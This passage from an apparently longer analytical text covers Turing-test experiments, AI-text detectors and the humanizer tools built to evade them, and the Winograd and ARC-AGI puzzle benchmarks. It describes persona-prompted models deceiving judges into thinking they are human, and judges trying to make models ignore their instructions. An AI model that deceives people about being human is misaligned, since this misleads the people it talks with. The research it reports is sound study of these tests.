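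Some of the models received only a basic prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included recent news and other facts that the human witnesses would know. A longer prompt added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human over the real person.

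| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

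GPT-4.5 with the persona passed the test in both groups. The evidence for LLaMa, an open model from Meta, is weaker. Jones and Bergen count it as passing among the undergraduates because its win rate there was not significantly below 50%. But it won 49 of 108 games, which is consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4o played only with the basic prompt, so the fair comparison for its 21% win rate is the 36% and 38% that the other models scored without a persona.

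The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model. The basic prompt had already told it to convince the interrogator, but it lacked an idea of which behaviour would be convincing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but are perhaps less able to work out what that takes. Jones and Bergen worked it out for them through small-scale optimization against the judges, trying five prompts and seven models beforehand and keeping the combinations that did best.

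The judges' behaviour helps explain why it worked. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their choice were a witness's writing style, such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they chose a witness for not knowing something, a cue the Shakespeare expert of 1991 had failed to give. Judges were also highly accurate when they said something bizarre, such as random keystrokes, or made standard attempts to get a model to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. Weintraub had recommended much the same thing for unmasking his own program.

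Jones and Bergen's reply to the charge that the model won with superficial tricks is only partly convincing. They argue that superficial style can make a model lose but cannot by itself make it win, because a winner has to seem more human than a real person. But the human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched the model if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The 73% is best read as the result of a coached model competing against uncoached people.

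Judges who pick the machine as the human 73% of the time are detecting a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it, so "indistinguishable" may be the wrong word. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of the games. Participants never learned after a round whether they had been right, so they could not discover their mistake. With feedback they might improve, though a new persona could undo that improvement.

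### A stricter reading of Turing's instructions

Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 interrogators each questioned the model and a person, with no time limit. All but one (97%) identified the machine. The team also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, to get the error rate that his criterion requires. Interrogators in those 37 games were right 43% of the time, not statistically different from guessing.

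Temtsin and colleagues attribute their different conclusion to the absence of a time limit. Their data cannot show this, because one wrong verdict is too few to reveal whether the length of a game mattered. Games against the machine averaged 14 minutes, and the team recommended a limit of 14 to 23 minutes for future tests with a 50% pass mark. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute experiment falls within that range, and both its language models passed.

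The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. The New Zealand prompt asked for formal language in replies of up to two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors, whereas the successful persona was casual and slangy. Even in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges spotted GPT-4o 79% of the time when it had no persona. The judges also differed between the studies. Temtsin and colleagues brought people into a laboratory, let them practise with the chat program, and excluded anyone from the computer science and philosophy departments.

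The man-and-woman game is the New Zealand study's most useful contribution because it provides a baseline that other experiments leave out. Interrogators were right in 43% of those games. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right 27% of the time with GPT-4.5, 41% with GPT-5 in the long version and 44% with LLaMa. The comparison is rough because the participants came from different countries and the baseline comes from only 37 games. Still, it suggests that using Turing's own criterion instead of a flat 50% would not have changed the verdict on GPT-4.5.

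### Short chats, lay judges and no reward for probing

Jones and Bergen also use the 15-minute experiment to answer the complaint that five minutes is too short. Interrogators could not stop early, and the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate was nine percentage points lower than in the five-minute version, and ELIZA's was about ten points lower. Either drop could be due to chance, but both were in the same direction.

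*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed people group discussions written by humans or by language models. Participants picked out the human discussion 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect. But participants could only read, and the main benefit of more time in a Turing test should be the chance to ask follow-up questions.

Some critics would prefer expert judges. Turing's forecast concerned an average interrogator, so lay judges fit it, but a bank or an election authority would want to know whether anyone can still tell a machine from a person. In Jones and Bergen's data, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. That is some evidence against a large benefit from casual familiarity, but it is little evidence about specialists who know where models fail. In 1991, computer experts could easily spot programs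 that fooled the public. But the expertise has to be the right kind. Shieber recalls a 1972 experiment with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists, who were used to patients giving irrelevant answers, could not tell its transcripts from those of real patients.

The participants also had no reward for being right, and some may not have tried. ELIZA's 23% win rate gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that every judge who tried recognized ELIZA and the rest guessed at random. Half of the guesses would favour ELIZA, so about 46% of verdicts would be guesses. If the same share guessed in GPT-4.5's games, its win rate among the judges who tried would be about 93%, because guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%. Guessing can therefore make a weak model look closer to a human than it is, but it cannot produce a win rate of 73%.

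Lazy judging is harder to rule out. An unmotivated judge may rely on slang and typos, which are part of the persona, while a judge with money at stake might type nonsense or set traps. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies try rewards, practice with feedback, expert judges, and tests of an hour or more.

### Moved goalposts and a bet with written rules

After a machine passes a famous test, people often decide that the test never measured what they cared about. Optimists call this moving the goalposts, and the Loebner Prize did it by changing its rules. Temtsin and colleagues recount that the organizers changed the condition for the $100,000 grand prize from a text conversation to a test that also requires a robot body, partly because chatbots were improving at the original test without showing any capacity for thought.

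The reaction to GPT-4.5 looks similar. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* cites the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who wrote that fluent language, like chess, does not conclusively prove general intelligence. Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Changing the standard is an evasion when someone accepts a test in advance and rejects it only because of the result. But people can also learn from the way a machine passed that the test was weaker than they had thought. And philosophers who argued decades ago that fooling people is poor evidence of intelligence are not changing their standard when they repeat the argument now.

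A written rule makes it possible to tell these cases apart. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor's essay for his side, in KurzweilAI's *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), argues that the computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, turns the disagreement into a procedure:

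1. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per interview.
2. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and the computer has to fool at least two judges.
3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.
4. The computer must meet both conditions.

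A three-member committee fills in the details. Each man can be represented on it, and the third member is neutral. The general rules can change only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent.

When Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014, Kurzweil did not claim the bet's $20,000 stake, which goes to charity. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. He had good reason to welcome a pass, but under the rules he had agreed to, a short chat with a supposed teenager did not count. For the same reason, Jones and Bergen's result does not settle the bet, and neither side has to argue that their experiment was never a real Turing test.

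The rules still leave room for dispute. "Unfair" is open to interpretation, and the committee chooses the judges. The rules set a minimum of three trials per session, but not how many the computer has to win. With only three judges, a machine could also pass by luck if there were no ranking condition. If each judge had an independent 30% chance of mistaking the machine for a person, it would fool at least two of them in about 22% of trials.

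*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, was about Kurzweil's bet, and 525 forecasters put his chance of winning at 85%. On a separate question about a long, informed and adversarial test, the median forecast for the first pass was May 2029.

Other tests published in 2026 extend the method to new languages, media and tasks, but are still far from two-hour interviews. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish. Thirty-six people completed the experiment, and judges had to ask at least three questions. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 37 AI systems and 1,916 human judges, on tasks ranging from conversation to estimating colours.

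*AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (上观新闻, 2026) reports the company Tavus's claim that 26 of 54 people (48%) took its system for a human in one-minute video calls, compared with 2.4% for its predecessor. Because this is a two-party test, 48% is a pass only if people accept real callers as human at about the same rate.

Jones and Bergen's conversations have become a benchmark. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) takes 557 pairs of their transcripts, each with one human and one AI witness, and scores language models on how well they pick out the human. The live judges could change tactics whenever a witness seemed suspicious, but the benchmark's questions and answers are fixed, so developers can train a model to judge them better.

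## Detectors of AI-written text, which are retrained as models change

A detector of AI-written text is a program that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. Teachers run detectors on essays, and some editors run them on submissions, which have multiplied since chatbots became common. According to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, and had to stop accepting new ones for a time.

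A detector does roughly the job of a judge in a Turing test, but it cannot question the writer. A text passes if the detector classifies it as human. A false positive is a human text that fails, and a false negative is an AI text that passes, so the capability gap is 100 points minus the sum of the two error rates.

### Predictable words and learned differences

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The usual summary is called perplexity:

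perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | preceding tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely options. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so detectors treat low perplexity as evidence that a machine wrote the text. The commercial detector GPTZero also uses how much predictability varies across a text. DetectGPT, a research method from 2023, makes slightly altered copies of a passage and checks how much less probable they are than the original. Machine text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, where almost any change makes it less likely.

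These methods need no training on labelled examples. But Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, note that they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, and a teacher rarely knows which model that was. They can also mistake human writing for machine writing. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to the model. That may be why a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book.

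Other detectors, including the commercial products Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers. Their makers train a neural network on many texts labelled as human or AI, and the network learns which differences distinguish the two. Both kinds of detector produce a score, and the user or the maker picks a threshold above which a text counts as AI. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI text.

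### A test that its maker can update

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 stay the same as models improve, but the maker of a detector can change the test whenever a new model appears, by having the model write thousands of passages and retraining the classifier on them. Pangram also reports using "hard-negative mining", searching for human texts that its detector wrongly flags as AI-written and training on those. A new CAPTCHA format often requires more effort from the people who take the test, but retraining a detector does not.

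Human examples are harder to replace than AI examples. Only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certain to be free of AI, and it gets older every year. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of published research papers. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013–2015, but they flagged 15% and 9% of those from 2023–2025. The flagged abstracts may be false positives or may have been written with AI, and nobody can tell which from the abstracts alone. Makers can therefore keep checking how much new AI text their detectors catch, but they have more trouble checking how often the detectors wrongly flag present-day writers.

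### The argument that detection must fail

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that retraining cannot help forever, using two quantities. AUROC, a common measure of a detector's accuracy, is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how different human and machine writing are. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a machine's text falls in the set and the chance that a person's does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

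The texts that a detector flags form one such set. Its detection rate minus its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed TV, which makes TV a ceiling on the capability gap. At a false-positive rate of x, the detection rate is at most x + TV, and of course never above 1. The area under that ceiling, as x runs from 0 to 1, gives the limit on accuracy:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, this comes to 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A school that tolerated false positives on 1% of human essays could then catch at most 21% of AI essays, however good its detector. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

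The inequality is a theorem, but the forecast built on it also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. There are too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so Sadasivan and colleagues offered two pieces of indirect evidence. They found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution in an artificial language simple enough for exact calculation. They also sorted tokens into five groups, both in real web text and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found that the larger models' sequences of groups were closer to the human ones. But this sorting hides most of the differences between texts, so the full distance could be much larger and need not follow the same trend.

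### Longer texts, and models not trained to sound human

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but reject the pessimistic conclusion. A detector may have several texts from the same source, and small differences add up. The total variation (TV) distance between a human collection and a machine collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent texts grows, unless the two kinds of writing are identical. The number of texts needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed. Repeated CAPTCHA rounds follow much the same rule.

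In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts from the same source instead of a single text. The second text probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If the scores for human and machine texts followed bell curves of equal width, doubling the evidence would raise the AUROC from 73% to only about 81%, so some of the gain may come from how the classifier was trained on pairs.

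There is good evidence that text length affects detection, though the effect varies between detectors. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cut texts to 50 words and found that the share of AI texts Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%, at a threshold that flags 1% of human texts. Another detector, Binoculars, was stable at all lengths.

The reply works best for a source such as a social-media account with hundreds of posts. A student may hand in only one essay, and a student who writes some essays and generates others doesn't provide repeated samples from one source. But a long essay contains many sentences, and the bound applies to whatever unit the detector judges. Human and machine writing can be close when compared sentence by sentence but far apart in passages of 500 words. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*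 (2023) notes that the impossibility result doesn't take length or the number of texts into account.

Another reason better models have not yet made detection hopeless is that developers now train chatbots to follow instructions and give helpful answers, which moves their style away from human writing. GPT-2, by contrast, was a base model, trained only to predict text, so improvement meant coming closer to human writing. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram often classify text from base models as overwhelmingly human, but not text from versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. They conclude that detectors respond largely to traces of this extra training. Sadasivan and colleagues may therefore have been right about base models, even though detectors work on chatbots. Detectors would work less well on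 a chatbot whose developer decided to make it write more like a person.

### The failures of 2023

The first widely used detectors performed so badly that the pessimists seemed right. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a free detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it flagged 26% of AI writing and 9% of human writing. That means 91% of the human texts and 74% of the AI texts passed as human, a gap of only 17 points. If 200 of 1,000 essays had come from a chatbot, the detector would have flagged 52 AI essays and 72 human ones at those rates, so 58% of the accusations would have been false.

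OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy and said it was researching better ways to establish where a text comes from. It had warned at launch that people could edit AI text to evade detection. It wrote that classifiers could be retrained in response, but that it was unclear whether detection had a long-term advantage.

Detectors also wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by people for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

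Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary made the TOEFL essays too predictable. The false-positive rate for these essays fell to 12% when they had ChatGPT enrich the word choice, and the rate for the American essays rose to 57% when they had it simplify them. This is good evidence that word choice drove the errors. It also means the detectors often flagged a person's own words and then passed a version that an AI had edited.

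The study was small, and most of its detectors used GPT-2 to measure predictability, so the 61% does not describe current products. But the two main studies of the detectors' later recovery give no separate results for non-native writers. It is therefore less certain that the bias has gone than that average accuracy has improved.

### Recovery under a cap on false accusations

By 2025 the best commercial detectors were far more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write matching passages. They set a maximum false-positive rate, which they call a policy cap, and chose each detector's threshold to stay within it. This makes the comparison fair, because a score of 0.7 can mean different things on different detectors. The table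 gives the share of AI passages each detector missed, with ranges across the four models.

| Detector | At most 0.5% of human texts flagged | At most 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | over 99% | over 99% |

Pangram was the only detector to meet the stricter 0.5% cap on flagged human passages without missing much more AI text. GPTZero's 100% miss rate under that cap makes it look worse than it is. Nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, and it flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. To get below 0.5%, Jabarian and Imas had to set the threshold so high that GPTZero flagged nothing.

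OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier, which was trained to recognize GPT-2 output, shows how a detector can fail on newer models if it isn't updated. Sadasivan and colleagues reported that a larger version caught all the AI text in one test while flagging 1% of human text, but the models in that test were much older and smaller than those of 2025. On the 2025 models, the classifier's AUROC was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 95% of human passages.

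Jabarian and Imas probably overstate the commercial detectors' accuracy somewhat. They set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors, and their human-written texts came from public datasets that a detector's maker could have used for training.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reduced the second problem by collecting its own human-written passages. It gathered 495 passages of about 500 words each, all published before 2022, from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from plain prompts of a few words, and another 297 after seeing five passages by one of the human writers and instructions to imitate the style. Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026, at their default settings.

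The three detectors missed 0, 2 and 1 of the 297 plain AI passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or somewhat more because each author supplied five passages. At 0.6%, a university that checked 50,000 human essays would wrongly flag about 300.

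Imitations were harder to detect. Pangram missed 10% of them, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing the miss rates were 25%, 24% and 29%, while in fiction none exceeded 5%. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" human and AI writing as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

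Detectors may struggle with scientific prose because they give it low scores whoever writes it. Karr and colleagues tested recent abstracts, and Pangram flagged 2% of those in chemistry and 27% of those in theology. It also caught fewer AI-edited abstracts in chemistry than in theology. A single threshold for all subjects would then miss more AI text in the sciences and lead to more accusations in the humanities.

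Epoch AI's results also bear on the impossibility argument. Since the gap cannot exceed TV, a gap of nearly 100 points on plain AI text means that human and machine passages of this length hardly overlapped. Models had improved greatly since 2023, but their default style was still far from the point where detection must fail. When models were given a few samples of an author's writing, the gap on scientific text fell to between 70 and 76 points. A better detector might recover some of that loss, so these figures don't show how close the imitations came to the originals.

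### Rewriting tools and detector scores

Nobody had asked the models that wrote the plain passages to evade detectors. Some users do want to evade them, and companies sell these users "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes public leaderboards that run 11 to 14 humanizers on the same texts every month and publish how commercial detectors classify the results. Detector scores have thus become a benchmark for tools built to evade detection.

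To test one commercial tool, Karr and colleagues had a Gemini model edit or rewrite 642 abstracts, then scored the results before and after running them through the tool. The table shows their figures for the 2013–2015 abstracts beside Epoch AI's. Neither detector flagged any human text in these comparisons, so the capability gap is the share of AI text caught.

| AI text | Pangram's gap, in points | GPTZero's gap, in points |
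|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (Epoch AI) | 100 | 99 |
| Imitation of an author (Epoch AI) | 90 | 89 |
| Imitation of a scientist (Epoch AI) | 75 | 76 |
| Edited or rewritten abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | 81 | 56 |
| The same abstracts after a rewriting tool | 1.5 | 4 |

In the last row, the detector nearly fails. Perversely, students who openly use AI to polish their own work therefore face more risk than students who generate an essay and disguise it. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts that the model had only been asked to improve, and 80% of the recent ones. These edits went beyond correcting grammar, so the figures don't measure the risk of using a spelling checker. Karr and colleagues recommend that schools never treat a detector's score as sufficient evidence of misconduct.

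Other tests of rewriting tools give quite different results. In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test of another tool, Pangram missed at most 5% of the tool's output in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. On the October 2026 leaderboard that Wang, Zhu and Chen analysed, seven detectors rated the weakest tool's output 13% likely to be human on average, and the strongest tool's 96%. The weakest tool came from the company whose product had beaten both detectors in Karr and colleagues' study, published in August. These results show that a success rate against detectors holds only for particular versions and conditions. They don't prove that the detectors had caught up, because the texts, settings and set of detectors differed.

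Developers can also train a rewriting model directly against detectors. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 study in which a model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for evading detection, reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a threshold that flags 1% of human text. Ordinary paraphrasing has become less effective against most detectors, as measured by AUROC. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues used it to cut the AUROC of detectors that rely on predictability from 96.5% to 25.2%. When Shill and Nandi applied a paraphraser from that period once, AUROC rose for five of nine detectors, apparently because the paraphraser leaves a recognizable style. But all nine caught fewer AI texts at the strict threshold, and the detection rate fell by more than half for three of them, so a higher AUROC did not mean better protection for a school that wants few false accusations.

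Focusing on evasion can obscure the harm to human writers. Shill and Nandi applied the same alterations to human text, which earlier evaluations had mostly left unaltered. Some detectors flagged nearly every human document after changes to the underlying characters that no reader would see. Cleaning the text beforehand fixed this problem but could not undo word substitutions.

Rewriting can also introduce errors into the user's text. Wang, Zhu and Chen checked whether numbers, dates, names and quotations survived rewriting by 11 commercial tools. Each tool changed or dropped at least one in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were just sample phrases, but ten of the tools changed a number or a name in at least 20% of documents. The leaderboards reward evasion and general similarity of meaning, so a tool can rise in the rankings while introducing errors,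 which is an example of Goodhart's law.

Some human writers now adapt to detectors too. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she wrote herself. She now avoids certain words and the em dash, and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose. If many writers do the same, detectors will change the human writing that detector makers need as a reference.

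### Upkeep and the pattern

Detectors are useful evidence for the claim that targeting a test speeds its defeat. Language models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, yet their ordinary prose became easier to detect. Detectors came closest to failing when someone used a tool built to evade them. The comparison is imperfect because detector makers were improving their products over the same years, but the pattern is hard to explain if capability alone decides how long a test lasts.

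Detectors may contradict the claim that targeted tests fail, depending on whether "one test" means a fixed version or a service that is retrained. Fixed versions behave much like other human-only tests. The GPT-2 classifier fell to about chance on text from newer models, and the versions of Pangram and GPTZero that Karr and colleagues used were nearly useless against one rewriting tool. But Pangram as a continuing service still separates human writing from most AI text. The CAPTCHA industry similarly survived the failure of individual formats.

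Detectors would be a real exception only if their makers repeatedly restored the gap against people trying to close it, without making the test harder for human writers. The evidence for that is thin. The recovery is clearest on plain AI text, where nobody was trying to evade detection, and writers such as McGraw bear some of the burden. A better test would run successive versions of one detector on text from both old and newly updated rewriting tools, and on fresh human text to check for false positives. Until someone does this, the better explanation is that detectors keep working because their makers keep updating them. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and call for regular public audits.

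Detectors have an advantage over CAPTCHAs because an essay or published article remains available for later checks, whereas a script that gets past a CAPTCHA already has its account. A writer who fools this year's detector may not fool next year's, so the detector's maker doesn't have to be ahead when the text first arrives. But honest writers face a new risk of false accusation each time someone rescans their old work.

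## Reasoning puzzles made easy for people and hard for machines

Detectors keep working because their makers keep retraining them. Some researchers have instead tried to write puzzles that would last without such upkeep. They pick tasks that seem to require an ability machines lack, such as common sense or working out a new rule from a few examples. Most people find these puzzles easy because they already have the ability. If the designers are right about what their puzzles require, a machine can pass only by acquiring it too. The Winograd Schema Challenge and the ARC-AGI series are the best-known attempts.

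### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The test-taker has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, although only one word differs and grammar gives no help. People seem to answer correctly because they know a large object won't go into a small container. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in his 1972 thesis.

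The design blocked some obvious shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, is right half the time. Question writers also had to avoid sentences that could be solved by word association. A sentence in which a racecar overtakes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is a bad example, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People answered about 95% of the questions correctly, and the programs of 2011 did little better than guessing.

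Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe how programs came to solve the test. Two of them had helped to create the test. At its only contest, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a set of 60 related pronoun problems. In May 2019, Kocijan's system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another team reached 90.1%. The successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text, usually with further training on similar sentences. The test's creators had published no training set because they saw no point in training a program specifically on Winograd schemas, but the team that reached 90.1% had collected about 44,000 similar problems from paid online workers.

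A score of 90.1% is slightly below the human score of 95%, but later systems closed most of that gap. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in an email to Davis in February 2011. He expected the challenge to attract engineers who would find clever tricks for this one narrow type of sentence without making progress on understanding language.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not show common sense, partly because of flaws in this particular test. Word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to resolve because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Another team corrected for lenient scoring, leftover clues and answers that had leaked into the training text, and models' scores dropped significantly.

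Their more general reason is that the designers had assumed a machine would have to solve the task the way people do. A person interprets the trophy sentence using knowledge of sizes and containers, but a model might use patterns in billions of sentences and be unable to apply the same fact when planning how to pack a box. Kocijan and colleagues cited the blunders of AI systems up to 2022 as evidence that machines still lacked common sense, but we can infer little about today's models from those mistakes. Their argument about the test doesn't depend on them, because passing wouldn't show that a model has common sense, even if it does.

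### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The Winograd test fell partly because developers could train on similar sentences. The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a test on which such training would not help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task known in advance is poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can "buy" any level of skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

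skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

The terms other than skill are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of that program the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising. Generalization difficulty is the part still to be worked out given both the system and the simplest program that handles every practice example. If that simple program also works on the real test, the difficulty is zero and the task has no weight.

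Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.1 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5. The second needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. An ordinary benchmark would rate them equal because both reach the same skill.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program. Chollet therefore built a set of puzzles that keeps priors and experience small for every test-taker. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 tasks that assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes object persistence, agents' pursuit of goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Each task has its own rule and typically shows two to five examples of it.

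A simplified version of one of Chollet's tasks shows how they work. In the first example, a five-by-five grid has a red cell at the top of a column and a blue cell at the bottom. In the output, the red cell is directly above the blue one. In the second example, the red cell is at the left end of a row and the blue cell is three places to its right. In the output, the red cell is directly to the left of the blue one. The test grid has a red cell at the bottom of a column and a blue cell three places above it.

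In both examples, the red cell moves toward the blue cell until they touch, so the answer has the red cell directly below the blue one. The first example alone would also fit a rule that red cells fall, but in the second the red cell moves sideways. The test-taker has to draw the whole output grid and gets no credit if a single cell is wrong.

Chollet called his hopes for the test "highly speculative". He acknowledged that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance at anything else, and that overlap between tasks might allow shortcuts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises a similar objection to the first, noting that nobody has presented evidence that ARC scores correlate meaningfully with fluid intelligence, the human ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Without such evidence, a high score shows that a system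 can solve ARC tasks, but inferring intelligence from it depends on how plausible the test's design is.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

AI systems scored poorly on the test for five years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of ready-made grid operations. Over the next four years developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score was still around 34% in early 2024, and GPT-4o scored 5%. In a contest later that year, with more than $1 million in prizes, some entries adapted to each task's examples during the test itself, and the best of them scored 55.5%.

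The puzzles were weaker than this record suggests. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that the entries to the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search. The organizers also used the same 100 private tasks in four contests and gave out about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants learned a little about the hidden tasks from each score, so their programs could gradually come to fit those tasks.

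On 20 December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, announced results for a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The foundation's estimates of the larger run's cost have ranged from $4,560 to $20,000 per task, compared with about $5 for a person.

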